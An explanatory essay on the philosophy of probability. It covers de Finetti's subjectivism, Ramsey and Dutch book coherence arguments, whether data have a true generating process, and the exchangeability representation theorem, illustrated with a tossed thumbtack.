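# Subjective and objective probability, and whether data have a true generating process

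## Two questions about probability and data

Probability puts a number between 0 and 1 on something uncertain, with 0 for what cannot happen and 1 for what must. Its mathematics began in the 1650s, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about games of chance, and most mathematicians now work from the rules that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. In their elementary form, the rules are that no probability is negative, that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. These rules let people compute new probabilities from old ones, but they don't determine what a probability measures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, suitably scaled lengths and masses obey the same rules, and nobody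 considers those probabilities.

Subjectivists, following the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, hold that a probability is some person's degree of belief and that nothing in the world corresponds to it. For them, the only limit on a person's probabilities is coherence, which means that no set of bets made at those probabilities can guarantee the person a loss. Objectivists hold that some probabilities are correct regardless of what anyone believes. Many of them mean chances, which are probabilities that belong to the physical world, as mass does. The dispute matters to statistics because statisticians commonly assume that their data came from a probability distribution, called the data generating process, and describe their work as learning about it.

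### A thumbtack tossed ten times

Someone tosses a thumbtack ten times, and it lands point up seven times and point down three times. What is the probability that it lands point up on the next toss? A thumbtack is a better example than a coin because a coin's symmetry tempts people to answer "one half" before seeing any data.

If we write 1 for point up and 0 for point down, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records of ten tosses. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each record so that the total is 1. For example, one distribution gives every record a probability of 1/1,024, while another gives far more probability to records that are mostly 1s. A statistical model is a family of such distributions, and a parameter is the number that identifies one member of the family.

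The usual model for the tack has one parameter, θ (theta), which is the probability that the tack lands point up on a single toss. It can take any value from 0 to 1. The model treats the tosses as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that θ is the same on every toss. "Independent" means that, once θ is fixed, the result of one toss doesn't change the probabilities for another. *Subjective probability modeling and its relation to the likelihood*, a set of lecture notes from Åbo Akademi University, opens with a thumbtack example and defends the i.i.d. assumption by symmetry, because nothing distinguishes one toss from another or suggests that tosses close together in time are more alike than tosses far apart.

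Independence allows multiplication. Any record with seven 1s and three 0s, in whatever order, has the probability

θ⁷(1 − θ)³.

This expression, viewed as a function of θ with the data held fixed, is the likelihood. It equals about 0.00098 at θ = 0.5, 0.00222 at θ = 0.7 and 0.00048 at θ = 0.9. It peaks at 0.7, the observed proportion, where the ten results are about 2.3 times as probable as at 0.5. The likelihood gives the probability of the data for each θ, not the probability of θ given the data. The area under its curve is 1/1,320, whereas a probability distribution over θ would have an area of 1.

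One common method stops here and takes the peak as the estimate of θ. With little data, this estimate can be absurd. If the tack had been tossed only twice and landed point down both times, the estimate would be 0, which would mean that the tack could never land point up.

Bayesian statistics, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, goes further and puts a probability distribution on θ itself. The prior describes how plausible each value of θ is before the tosses, and the posterior how plausible each value is afterwards. Bayes' theorem, which follows directly from the definition of conditional probability, connects them:

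posterior = (likelihood × prior) / (probability of the data).

The denominator is the average of the likelihood over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior total 1. Suppose the prior is uniform, so that intervals of θ of equal length are equally plausible. The prior density is then 1 everywhere, the denominator is the area 1/1,320, and the posterior density is 1,320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is the Beta(8,4) distribution. Miller (2015) derives the general rule in *Lecture Notes on Bayesian Statistics*. A Beta(a,b) prior has a density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and each toss that lands point up adds one to a, while each that lands point down adds one to b. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), so seven up and three down lead to Beta(8,4).

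Each possible θ gives a probability that the next toss lands point up, and averaging these over the posterior gives a single probability. The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a + b), so this probability is 8/12, or about 0.67. The distribution of future observations calculated in this way from past ones is called the predictive distribution. The result is a little below 7/10 because a uniform prior has the same effect as two extra tosses, one up and one down. After two tosses that both landed point down, the same method gives 1/4, which is more sensible than 0.

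The answer depends on the prior, even when everyone does the arithmetic correctly. A person who starts from Beta(50,50), and so is fairly confident that θ is near one half, gets 57/110, or about 0.52, from the same ten tosses. If the tack went on to land point up 700 times in 1,000, this person would say 0.68 and the person with the uniform prior would say 0.70.

This calculation seems to use two kinds of probability. The prior and posterior look like degrees of belief, because a claim about θ is "categorically true or false" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistics*, 2014), rather than true in some proportion of cases. The θ in the likelihood looks like a property of the tack that the tosses gradually reveal. But the calculation gives 8/12 whether or not the tack has such a property.

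### Uncertainty before and after the event

In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, published in Scientific American, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes an exercise he does with a coin. Before flipping it, he asks an audience for the probability of heads, and people readily reply "50–50". He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks for their probability that it is heads now. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly give the same answer. The uncertainty in the first question is usually called aleatory, because the flip has yet to happen. In the second it is epistemic, because the result is settled and Spiegelhalter knows it, but the audience does not.

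The covered coin is awkward for anyone who defines probability as the proportion of heads in a long run of similar flips, because this flip is over and nothing about it is still random. Saint Louis University's *Intro to Bayesian Statistics* uses the same case to recommend reading probability as certainty of belief, so that "50/50" makes as much sense after the toss as before. An objectivist can accept this and still distinguish the chance of heads, which was one half and became 0 or 1 when the coin landed, from the audience's confidence, which did not change because they had not learned the result.

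Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that even the first answer depended on the audience's trust in him. This is good evidence that people's stated probabilities depend on their assumptions, but weaker evidence against objective chances, since an objectivist will reply that the chance of heads was always 1 and the audience was wrong.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less firm than the exercise suggests. Miller says a coin in flight is a fairly simple physical system, and its starting conditions essentially determine how it lands. If someone could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb, much of the aleatory uncertainty would turn out to be ignorance too.

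The same distinction applies to the thumbtack. If someone tosses it an eleventh time and covers it with a cup, a person who hasn't seen the result still has reason to say the probability is 8/12. Uncertainty about θ, by contrast, is epistemic from the start, because θ, if it exists, has its value before the first toss, and the tosses only reduce our ignorance of it.

### The true theta and the source of the data

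Does this thumbtack have a true θ, and did a probability distribution produce these ten results? These are different questions, though statisticians often treat them as one. The first is about how the tack tends to behave, and it makes sense even if nobody ever tosses the tack. The second is about how one particular record came about. In the textbook usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, a hypothesis about θ is true if and only if its distribution is the one from which the data are generated, so anyone who speaks of a true θ in this sense already assumes a generating distribution.

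Experiments with thumbtacks show how the answers to the two questions might differ. In 1994 Laurel Beckett and Persi Diaconis published results from 320 runs of nine flicks each, which the statistical software package REBayes reproduces in *Beckett and Diaconis flipping tacks data*. Two people flicked 16 tacks on ten surfaces, from rugs to bathroom floors. The proportion of flicks that landed point up varied considerably from tack to tack, as one would expect if each tack had its own tendency. But a tack may well behave differently on a rug and on tiles, in which case a true θ would belong to the combination of tack, surface and person. Each flick also started from the position in which the tack had last landed, so the flicks may not be independent. Someone who believes in physical chances could accept that a tack has a chance of landing point up under stated conditions and still doubt that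 any i.i.d. distribution produced a given run.

The milder version of that doubt is that the i.i.d. model is misspecified because the data came from a more complicated distribution that the model leaves out. The stronger version, held by the statistician Philip Dawid, is that no distribution produced the data.

Crime figures make the stronger version easier to take seriously. In the nineteenth century the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet marvelled at how steadily the same crimes recurred from year to year, and looked for the laws of society behind them. In Understanding Uncertainty's *A predictable pattern of murder?*, a Cambridge group analysed the homicides that London's Metropolitan Police recorded between April 2004 and March 2007. The group excluded 12 homicides of unknown date and 13 from the bombings of 7 July 2005, which left 483 over 1,095 days, an average of 0.44 a day. It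 then compared the daily counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a constant average rate.

| Homicides in a day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days predicted | 705.2 | 310.3 | 68.3 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Days observed | 713 | 299 | 66 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

A formal test gave no evidence against the Poisson distribution. Using it here meant assuming that murders are unconnected events, with about a 1 in 50 chance of one in any hour. The group treated that assumption as a pretence and wrote that "murders do not occur in this way". It also found that the rate was about 60% higher on Saturdays than on other days, though allowing for this barely changed the fit. So a distribution can closely match a country's or a city's figures even when nobody believes in the mechanism it describes. The match doesn't show whether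 some other distribution, with a rate that changes by the day, generated the figures.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, press the objection by asking what the true distribution could be when we predict which people in the United Kingdom will commit a crime within the next year. One candidate is the actual record of the whole population over a decade or two. The "true" probability then depends on the period chosen, because the proportion of people with an unusual combination of characteristics who offend may differ a good deal between a ten-year record and a twenty-year one.

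Someone can accept that there are chances in physics and still hold that no distribution generated the crime figures. For example, they may regard a radium atom's probability of decaying within a year, roughly 0.0004, as a fact about the atom. Höltgen and Williamson are not persuaded that quantum theory establishes chances, but they argue that their case would hold even if it did. Tiny differences in circumstance might put a coin's quantum probability of heads above one half on one toss and below it on the next, and nobody could find out which. Spiegelhalter allows that, outside the quantum world, it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability for roulette wheels, gas molecules and genetic inheritance, but he refuses to do so for sport, economics or the weather.

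Data can also come from a probability distribution when the things studied involve no chance themselves. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, consider a researcher who wants to know what proportion of women in shelters for abused spouses want restraining orders. If the researcher drew names by lottery from a list of every shelter resident in the area, each possible sample would have a known probability. The parameter would be the share of women on the list who want an order. Such a list is a finite population, meaning an actual, countable set of cases.

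Berk and Freedman observe that the researcher usually has data only on the women who happen to be in one shelter, and treats them as a random sample from all the residents whom the same social processes could have produced. That population is imaginary, and it is defined circularly as whatever population would make the data a random sample. The ten thumbtack results are in much the same position, since nobody drew them from a list of all the tosses the tack could ever have. Saying that a distribution produced them is therefore a claim about how tossing works, and it needs its own justification.

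### Two senses of "objective"

The word "objective" causes further confusion. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, quote a dictionary that defines it both as "existing outside of the mind" and as "not influenced by feelings". They find the word unhelpful in statistics and would replace it with more specific ones, such as transparency and impartiality. The two definitions lead to different claims about probability. An objective probability may be a fact about the world, such as the chance that a radium atom decays, or it may be the degree of belief that reason requires of anyone with the same evidence, whatever their temperament. A geologist makes the second kind of judgment when assessing how strongly the seismological data support the prediction of a major earthquake in California this decade.

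In the first sense, the claim about the tack is that its shape and weight give it a definite chance of landing point up, which 8/12 estimates. In the second sense, the claim is that a person who knows nothing about the tack except the ten results *ought* to believe to degree 8/12 that it will land point up next. Someone who makes the second claim but denies that chances exist is still an objectivist, because they hold that one answer is correct whatever people believe. A subjectivist rejects both claims and thinks 8/12 is right only for people who started with a uniform prior.

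The second claim needs a rule that fixes the prior, and the traditional candidate is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. The principle can give conflicting answers when the possibilities form a continuum. Under the i.i.d. model, θ² is the probability that two tosses in a row both land point up. A person with no information about θ has none about θ² either, and could just as reasonably spread belief evenly over θ². The prior for θ is then Beta(2,1), and the same ten tosses lead to 9/13, about 0.69, instead of 8/12. The gap is small here and shrinks as tosses accumulate, but it means that the principle alone does not single out the belief that reason requires. Anyone who defends 8/12 as objective in this sense has to explain why belief should be spread evenly over θ rather than θ². Defending it as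 an estimate of a chance instead requires showing that the tack has one.

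## De Finetti's case that probability does not exist

De Finetti thought nobody could show that a thumbtack has a chance of landing point up, because he found no meaning in the claim. In the preface to the 1974 English edition of his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote in capital letters that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST." He writes that giving up phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches was an essential step towards scientific thinking. He adds objective probability to the list and calls it "an illusory attempt to exteriorize or materialize our true probabilistic beliefs". The preface is missing from a later reprint of the book, but the blog Bayesian Spectacles reproduces it.

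De Finetti accepted that people are more uncertain about some things than about others, and he regarded the mathematics of probability as the right tool for keeping these degrees of belief consistent. The uncertainty could concern the future, a half-forgotten event or a calculation nobody has done. His example in the preface is a table of digits. Someone guessing the digits would go about it the same way whether they were random or were the 2,001st to 3,000th decimal places of π, which anyone with enough patience could compute.

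For the same reason, de Finetti thought it irrelevant whether the world is deterministic. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had also treated probability as a measure of ignorance, but he believed that every event follows necessarily from earlier ones. Discovering an event without a cause would damage Laplace's position but not de Finetti's, since de Finetti held that a person's probabilities depend only on what that person knows and doesn't know.

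### His reasons for the denial

In *Probabilism*, first published in Italian in 1931, de Finetti (1989) counts a statement as objective only if we know when to call it true and when to call it false. "It will rain tomorrow" is objective in this sense, but "The probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7" is not, because neither rain nor a dry day would show whether it was true. He writes that whatever probability a person gives, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong".

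He took this standard partly from physics. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, quotes de Finetti's Paris lectures of 1937, in which he holds up Einstein's treatment of simultaneity as a model. People had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein asked how anyone would check, and described a procedure using light signals. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, calls de Finetti's approach "Machian", after the physicist Ernst Mach, because it gives meaning only to what people can observe.

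De Finetti argues that symmetry does not supply the missing test. If a lottery uses 90 balls of the same size and weight, every ball seems to have the same probability of coming out, whatever anyone thinks. But the balls carry different numbers and lie in different places when the draw begins. People ignore these differences because they judge them irrelevant to the result, and that judgement is already an opinion about probabilities.

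De Finetti also argues that defining probability by frequency is circular. If a coin lands heads about 500 times in 1,000 tosses, most people would say that this confirms a probability of one half. But a probability of one half only makes it very probable that the proportion of heads will be close to one half, and any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences could still occur. Anyone who defines probability by frequency therefore has to explain "very probable", which is the notion they set out to define. De Finetti adds that it is a matter of convention which events count as repetitions of the same thing.

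He also takes up an objection from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who pointed out that insurance companies rely on the probability calculus and pay real dividends. De Finetti answers that the managers budget so that they are practically certain of a profit. When the profit arrives, what they expected has happened, and he sees nothing left to explain. This is the least convincing part of the essay. Some insurers expect a profit just as confidently and go bankrupt, so his answer leaves open what the solvent ones got right. He partly addresses this by remarking that people whose forecasts always failed would stop making them. But then the managers' confidence depends on a record of deaths and fires that is independent of their opinions, and an objectivist will say that chances explain that record.

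### Prices and sure losses

De Finetti needed a way to measure degrees of belief to meet his own standard, so he used bets. A person's probability for rain tomorrow is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Someone whose price is £0.60 has a probability of 0.6.

Having to trade in either direction gives the person a reason to name an honest price. The philosopher Donald Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, compares the procedure with asking a dealer what a share is worth. A dealer who knows that the customer wants to sell will quote a low price, and one who knows that the customer wants to buy will quote a high price. A dealer who doesn't know whether the customer wants to buy or sell has reason to quote an honest one. So the person names a price before an opponent decides whether to buy or sell, and how much.

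Some prices guarantee Anna a loss. Suppose she names £0.60 for the bet on rain and £0.60 for a bet that pays £1 if it does *not* rain. The opponent sells her both for £1.20, and since exactly one of them pays £1, she loses £0.20. If she names £0.40 for each, the opponent buys both from her for £0.80, and she loses £0.20 because she must pay out £1. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1. The same reasoning applies to any list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur.

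The addition rule follows. A football match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win, so Anna's prices for these three, say £0.50, £0.30 and £0.20, must add up to £1. Her prices for "home win or draw" and for an away win must also add up to £1, so the first has to be £0.80, the sum of her prices for a home win and a draw.

The rule for conditional probability follows from bets that both sides cancel under some condition. Suppose Anna's price for a bet on rain is £0.60, and her price for a bet that her train will be late, refunded if it doesn't rain, is £0.50. To avoid a certain loss, she must price a bet on "rain and a late train" at 0.6 × 0.5, or £0.30. If she names £0.40, the opponent sells her this bet, buys the refundable bet from her for £0.50, and buys half a bet on rain from her for £0.30. On a dry day she returns the £0.50, so she has paid £0.40 and received £0.30, a loss of £0.10.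 On a wet day she has received £0.40 more than she has paid, but she then owes £0.50 on balance whether or not the train is late, so she again loses £0.10.

Gillies also proves the converse, that prices obeying the rules of probability never expose anyone to a sure loss. For a list of outcomes, if the opponent's gain in each outcome is multiplied by Anna's price for that outcome, the results always add up to zero when her prices add up to 1, so the opponent cannot gain in every outcome. Coherent degrees of belief are therefore exactly those that obey the rules of probability, in the version that adds finitely many probabilities at a time. De Finetti derived the mathematics of probability without assuming that any probability is a fact about the world.

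### Ramsey's independent argument

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had already reached much the same result in *Truth and Probability* (1926), but the essay was published in 1931, the year after he died. According to Gillies, de Finetti had a complete account by April 1928, was the first to publish, and seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937.

Ramsey was arguing against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that a logical relation between evidence and conclusion fixes how strongly any rational person should believe the conclusion. Ramsey could not perceive such relations. He suspected that nobody else could either, since people agreed so little about particular cases. He proposed to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right but could cross a field to ask.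 The further the traveller would walk, the weaker the belief. Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth 10 units to the traveller and arriving at the wrong place 4, and that the longest walk the traveller would accept costs 1.5. The degree of belief is then

1 − 1.5/(10 − 4) = 0.75.

At that degree of belief, asking and not asking are equally good. Asking gives 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and not asking gives an average of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

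An obvious objection to the sure-loss argument is that a person can decline to bet. Ramsey answers that we bet all the time. When we go to the station, for example, we are betting that a train will run. He also treats the loss as a symptom of a worse problem, which is that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability would choose differently depending on how the same options were presented. He considers this absurd.

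Ramsey did not conclude that probability does not exist, and he warned that his account of belief should not prejudge what probability means in physics. He also compared degrees of belief to electric current, which scientists first knew only through its effect on a magnetic needle. An objectivist can borrow the comparison and say that we know chances through the frequencies they produce. De Finetti could reply that a needle at rest is evidence against a current, whereas no sequence of heads and tails contradicts a chance of one half. The objectivist would answer that scientists often reject a hypothesis because it makes the data extremely improbable, even when the data do not contradict it. Whether this answer is good enough depends on whether one accepts de Finetti's standard for a meaningful statement, and the sure-loss argument gives no reason to accept it.

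### A penalty for forecasts

Because a bet needs an opponent, de Finetti decided in one of his last papers that betting belonged to the theory of games. By then he preferred to penalise forecasts by their squared error. If a person gives an event the probability x, the penalty is (1 − x)² when the event happens and x² when it does not. People minimise their expected penalty by announcing the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes in rain to degree 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for announcing 0.7, 0.25 for announcing 0.5 and 0.30 for announcing 1.

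Suppose Anna announces 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. Her total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she had announced 0.5 and 0.5, her penalty would have been 0.50 either way. She could have made this improvement without knowing anything about the weather.

An incoherent forecaster can always make this improvement. The two forecasts are the coordinates of a point. Rain is the point (1, 0), no rain is the point (0, 1), and the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the point for the outcome that occurs. Coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between the two outcomes. Moving a forecast from off the line to the nearest point on it brings it closer to both ends. For instance, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4, and the penalty falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. No move from a point on the line brings a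 forecast closer to both ends. Other continuous penalties that reward honest forecasts give the same result.

The argument shows that an incoherent forecaster could have done better whatever the outcome, but it doesn't show that coherent forecasters do well. If Anna had announced 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain, her forecast would have been coherent, but her penalty on a wet day would have been 1.62, about three times the penalty for her incoherent forecast.

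### Are betting prices beliefs?

The price a person puts on a bet may reflect more than belief. Ramsey pointed out that an extra pound means less to a person the more they have, that some people enjoy gambling, and that people may not take bets seriously if the stakes are very small. Gillies thinks that an experimenter can usually find a stake that is neither ruinous nor trivial. He mentions that de Finetti used to have his students name prices for the results of Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in, and that the porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best.

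Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, discusses the problem that the value of money may depend on the event being bet on. Suppose a farmer believes in a drought to degree 0.2, and a pound would be worth three times as much to her in a drought as in a normal year. She would break even paying about £0.43 for a bet that pays £1 in a drought, because 0.2 × 3 × 0.57 roughly equals 0.8 × 0.43. Her price for the opposite bet would be £0.57. The two prices add up to £1, so no opponent can make her lose for certain, yet neither price matches her degree of belief. Choosing the stakes carefully does not solve this problem, since even a penny would be worth three times as much to her in a drought.

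Nau accepts this. He argues that no numerical measure of pure belief, free of attitudes towards money, exists. There are only betting rates, which other writers call risk-neutral probabilities, and he thinks statistics can manage perfectly well with them. He presents this as a defence of de Finetti, but it weakens subjectivism as a claim about belief, because 0.43 reflects what the farmer would pay and is not her degree of belief in a drought.

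Most theorists from the American statistician Leonard Savage onwards have tried to separate belief from value by imagining prizes that are worth the same whatever happens. In Ramsey's version, a person ranks all possible courses of the world. Gillies calls this "pure fantasy" and would rather put up with the defects of money.

Another of de Finetti's starting points, which Suppes describes from the 1937 lectures, uses only comparisons, such as "rain is more probable than snow". De Finetti requires that the comparisons form a consistent order, that every uncertain event fall between the impossible and the certain, and that adding the same incompatible event to both sides of a comparison leave it unchanged. Numbers come from comparing events with a set of cases that the person finds equally probable. If Anna thinks rain more probable than drawing one of 59 marked balls from a bag of 100, and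 less probable than drawing one of 61, her probability is about 0.6. Without the equally probable cases, the other conditions do not guarantee that any probabilities fit the comparisons. In 1959 the mathematicians Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a set of comparisons among events built from only five outcomes that satisfies those conditions but fits no probabilities.

Comparing probabilities doesn't involve money, but we still have to find out how the farmer compares them. If we ask whether she would prefer a prize in a drought or a prize for drawing a marked ball, her answer depends partly on how much money is worth to her in a drought. If we ask which is more probable, we have to take her word for it, which de Finetti introduced bets to avoid.

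### Is coherence too weak?

A coherent opinion can be absurd. De Finetti's example is a numerologist who believes to degree 0.9 that the number 7 will come up in a lottery draw and to degree 0.8 that 39 will. Coherence requires only that he believe to degree at least 0.7 that both will come up, because the probabilities he gives to 7 and 39 failing to appear, 0.1 and 0.2, add up to 0.3. De Finetti agreed that the man was crazy, but he compared this verdict to his reaction to someone who thinks castor oil is the most delicious drink in the world. He would shudder, but he would not know what it meant to say that the person was in error.

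The comparison with taste is hard to accept, because someone who loves castor oil can drink it happily for years, while a numerologist who buys lottery bets at those prices will very probably run out of money. De Finetti could be practically certain of this, but he could not say that the numerologist's probabilities were mistaken, even after the money ran out.

Ramsey's defence is that ordinary logic has the same limitation. A valid argument can start from silly premises, and nobody blames logic for that. Before a draw from an urn, he says, a man may expect whatever he likes, provided his expectations fit together. But Ramsey also wanted beliefs to be "consistent not merely with one another but also with the facts", and he thought this called for a larger logic of what is reasonable. That concedes much of the objection, but not that the world contains chances.

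De Finetti distinguished caprice from instinct to argue that subjective probabilities are not arbitrary. People do not pick their opinions at random and cannot change them at will. He could add that shared evidence often brings opinions together, but he would not say that the opinions people settle on are correct.

Suppes thinks coherence is too weak a requirement for science, where researchers should base their prior probabilities on serious past experience. He also finds it surprisingly hard to achieve. In a simplified version of his example, X, Y and Z each take the value +1 or −1. Bob thinks that X and Y agree 80% of the time, Y and Z 85%, and X and Z 62.5%. But X can differ from Z only when X differs from Y or Y differs from Z. By Bob's first two estimates, that happens at most 35% of the time, so X and Z must agree at least 65% of the time. Bob's estimates are therefore incoherent,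 but he will probably never notice, and with dozens of quantities hardly anyone could check.

De Finetti conceded in 1960 that no real person avoids contradictions in complicated cases. He saw coherence as a standard people can use to criticise and correct their opinions. In the part of the preface reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)*, he says that the subjective theory has a "normative-behaviouristic basis".

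The digits of π are a problem even for the standard of coherence. The 2,001st decimal place is mathematically determined, so on a strict reading a coherent person gives probability 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. Someone who gives each digit 1/10 would lose bets to anyone who had looked it up. Ramsey accepted that a logic which allows reasonable doubt about a mathematical truth must sometimes conflict with formal logic. De Finetti's treatment of the example works only if a "sure" loss means a loss under every possibility that the person cannot yet rule out, which makes coherence depend on what each person knows.

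### What "does not exist" means

Readers still disagree about how to interpret de Finetti's claim that probability does not exist. In a 2024 Nature essay, reprinted in Scientific American, Spiegelhalter argues that a 70% probability of rain, unlike a forecast temperature, has no true value to measure the next day, because there is no "probability-ometer". He allows exceptions such as dice, gases and genetic inheritance, but calls their probabilities only "pseudo-objective", since these processes may be deterministic and just complicated enough to have stable long-run proportions. De Finetti made no such exception, although he admitted in 1931 that the dispute has little practical interest for dice and lotteries, because nearly everyone holds the same opinion about them. Spiegelhalter concludes that probability probably doesn't exist, but that it is often useful to act as if it did. He bases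 this on a theorem by de Finetti, under which someone who thinks the order of a series of outcomes is irrelevant should bet as if an unknown chance governed them.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*, agrees that probability doesn't exist, but only in the sense that straight lines and real numbers don't. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground don't add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth isn't flat. He objects to Spiegelhalter's treating probability as a special case, because all mathematical models are human constructions.

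Gelman's point is correct about models but much weaker than de Finetti's thesis. A believer in chances can accept it and say that a chance of one half idealises something real about a coin, as a straight line idealises the edge of a table. We can measure how far the table's edge departs from the line. De Finetti's complaint was that we have no comparable way to check the probability of rain. Gelman's analogy doesn't answer this complaint, since it works only if there is something in the world for the probability to approximate.

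Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects that Spiegelhalter's "as if" turns probability into a convenient fiction. According to Costa, de Finetti regarded probability as the logic of coherent belief, which people must follow to avoid contradicting themselves. Costa quotes de Finetti's preface as calling for an end to superstitious beliefs about "objective" probabilities. The preface does not contain that wording, and the superstitions it names are phlogiston, the ether, and fairies and witches. The original text supports Costa's reading better, because de Finetti goes on to say that probability is a misconception "if regarded as something endowed with some kind of objective existence". The condition shows that he rejected one view of probability but kept the concept.

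Costa is right that de Finetti took the rules of probability to be binding on anyone who has degrees of belief. But Spiegelhalter's "as if" concerns objective chances, and the texts support him there, since de Finetti was willing to use chances in calculations as long as nobody took them for facts. In a passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reproduces, de Finetti writes that the definitions of probability by symmetry, logic and frequency are useless by themselves but become "valid auxiliary devices" inside the subjective theory. Gillies also quotes him as calling the exactness of numerical probabilities a fruitful fiction. Berkovitz, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, goes further than Spiegelhalter and reads de Finetti himself as an instrumentalist, for whom probabilities are tools and not descriptions of the world.

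## Exchangeability: how beliefs alone produce a model with an unknown parameter

De Finetti wanted to keep the usual thumbtack calculation, in which a statistician treats the tosses as i.i.d. with an unknown θ and puts a prior on θ. But he held that the tack has no objective chance of landing point up. The calculation then seems to make no sense, because the prior is an opinion about a quantity that doesn't exist.

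He couldn't drop θ and treat the tosses as independent, either. Bernardo and Smith (2000) point out in *Modelling*, a chapter of their textbook on Bayesian theory, that a person who does this cannot learn from experience. Someone who gives every toss a probability of 1/2 of landing point up, independently of the others, will still say 1/2 after a thousand tosses that all land point up. To learn, a person needs beliefs under which one result changes the probability of another, and there are infinitely many such sets of beliefs. De Finetti's solution, published in 1930, starts from a judgement about order.

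### Ignoring the order of the tosses

Suppose Anna thinks the order of the tosses doesn't matter. For any number of tosses, she gives the same probability to any two records with the same number of 1s, so 1101 is as probable for her as 0111. Her beliefs about the tosses are then exchangeable. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible records, but Anna only needs eleven probabilities, one for each number of point-up landings from 0 to 10. If she gives probability 0.12 to seven point-up landings in ten tosses, each of the 120 records with seven 1s gets probability 0.001.

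Exchangeable beliefs need not be independent. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) mentions a famous example, George Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it along with another of the same colour. The probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. Red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so does black, red, red. The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability of the sequence, but each draw changes the probabilities for the next one.

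Exchangeability is a feature of Anna's opinions. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that de Finetti did not mean it as a physical property of the sequence or of the mechanism behind it. Bernardo and Smith, who also use the example of a thumbtack, expect most observers to judge the tosses exchangeable if the conditions stay the same and the time order seems irrelevant. Someone who noticed the tack bending a little on each landing would probably not judge them exchangeable.

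### The representation theorem

Suppose Anna's beliefs cover an unlimited series of tosses and are exchangeable for any number of them. De Finetti proved that there is then a single probability distribution Q, over the numbers from 0 to 1, such that her probability for any particular record of n tosses with k point-up landings is

P(record) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dQ(θ).

The integral is the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the possible values of θ, weighted by Q. Statisticians call this a mixture of i.i.d. distributions. For example, suppose Q gives probability 1/2 to θ = 0.4 and 1/2 to θ = 0.7. Anna's probability that one toss lands point up is then 0.55, and her probability that two tosses both land point up is the average of 0.16 and 0.49, or 0.325. If the first toss lands point up, her probability that the second will too is therefore 0.325/0.55, or about 0.59.

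This is exactly the formula that a Bayesian would use with the i.i.d. model and the prior Q. But Anna had only probabilities for records of tosses, each of which she could bet on, and she assumed no model, parameter or prior.

We can see why the theorem is true by picturing draws from an urn, and Bernardo and Smith give a proof along these lines, taken from Heath and Sudderth. Suppose Anna is interested in the first n tosses out of a much larger number N, and the results of all N tosses are written on balls in an urn, K of which are marked "up". If Anna knew K, every order of the N results would still be equally probable for her, so her probabilities for the first n tosses would be the same as for drawing n balls blindly from the urn without putting any back. She doesn't know K, so she averages over its possible values, using her own probabilities for them.

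Suppose the urn grows while the proportion of "up" balls stays at 0.7. The probability that the first two balls drawn are both "up" is 14/20 × 13/19, or about 0.479, with 20 balls and about 0.4899 with 2,000. With replacement, it would be 0.49. Taking a few balls out of a huge urn hardly changes the proportion of "up" balls among those left, so the draws become more like independent draws, each with probability K/N of "up". In the limit, the probability of a record with k ups is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where θ is the proportion K/N, and Anna's opinion about that proportion becomes Q.

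### What happens to theta and the prior

For someone whose beliefs about the tosses are exchangeable, θ is the proportion that would land point up in the long run, and the prior is an opinion about that proportion. The theorem also implies that Anna must give probability 1 to the proportion converging to a limit, though she may be very unsure what that limit is.

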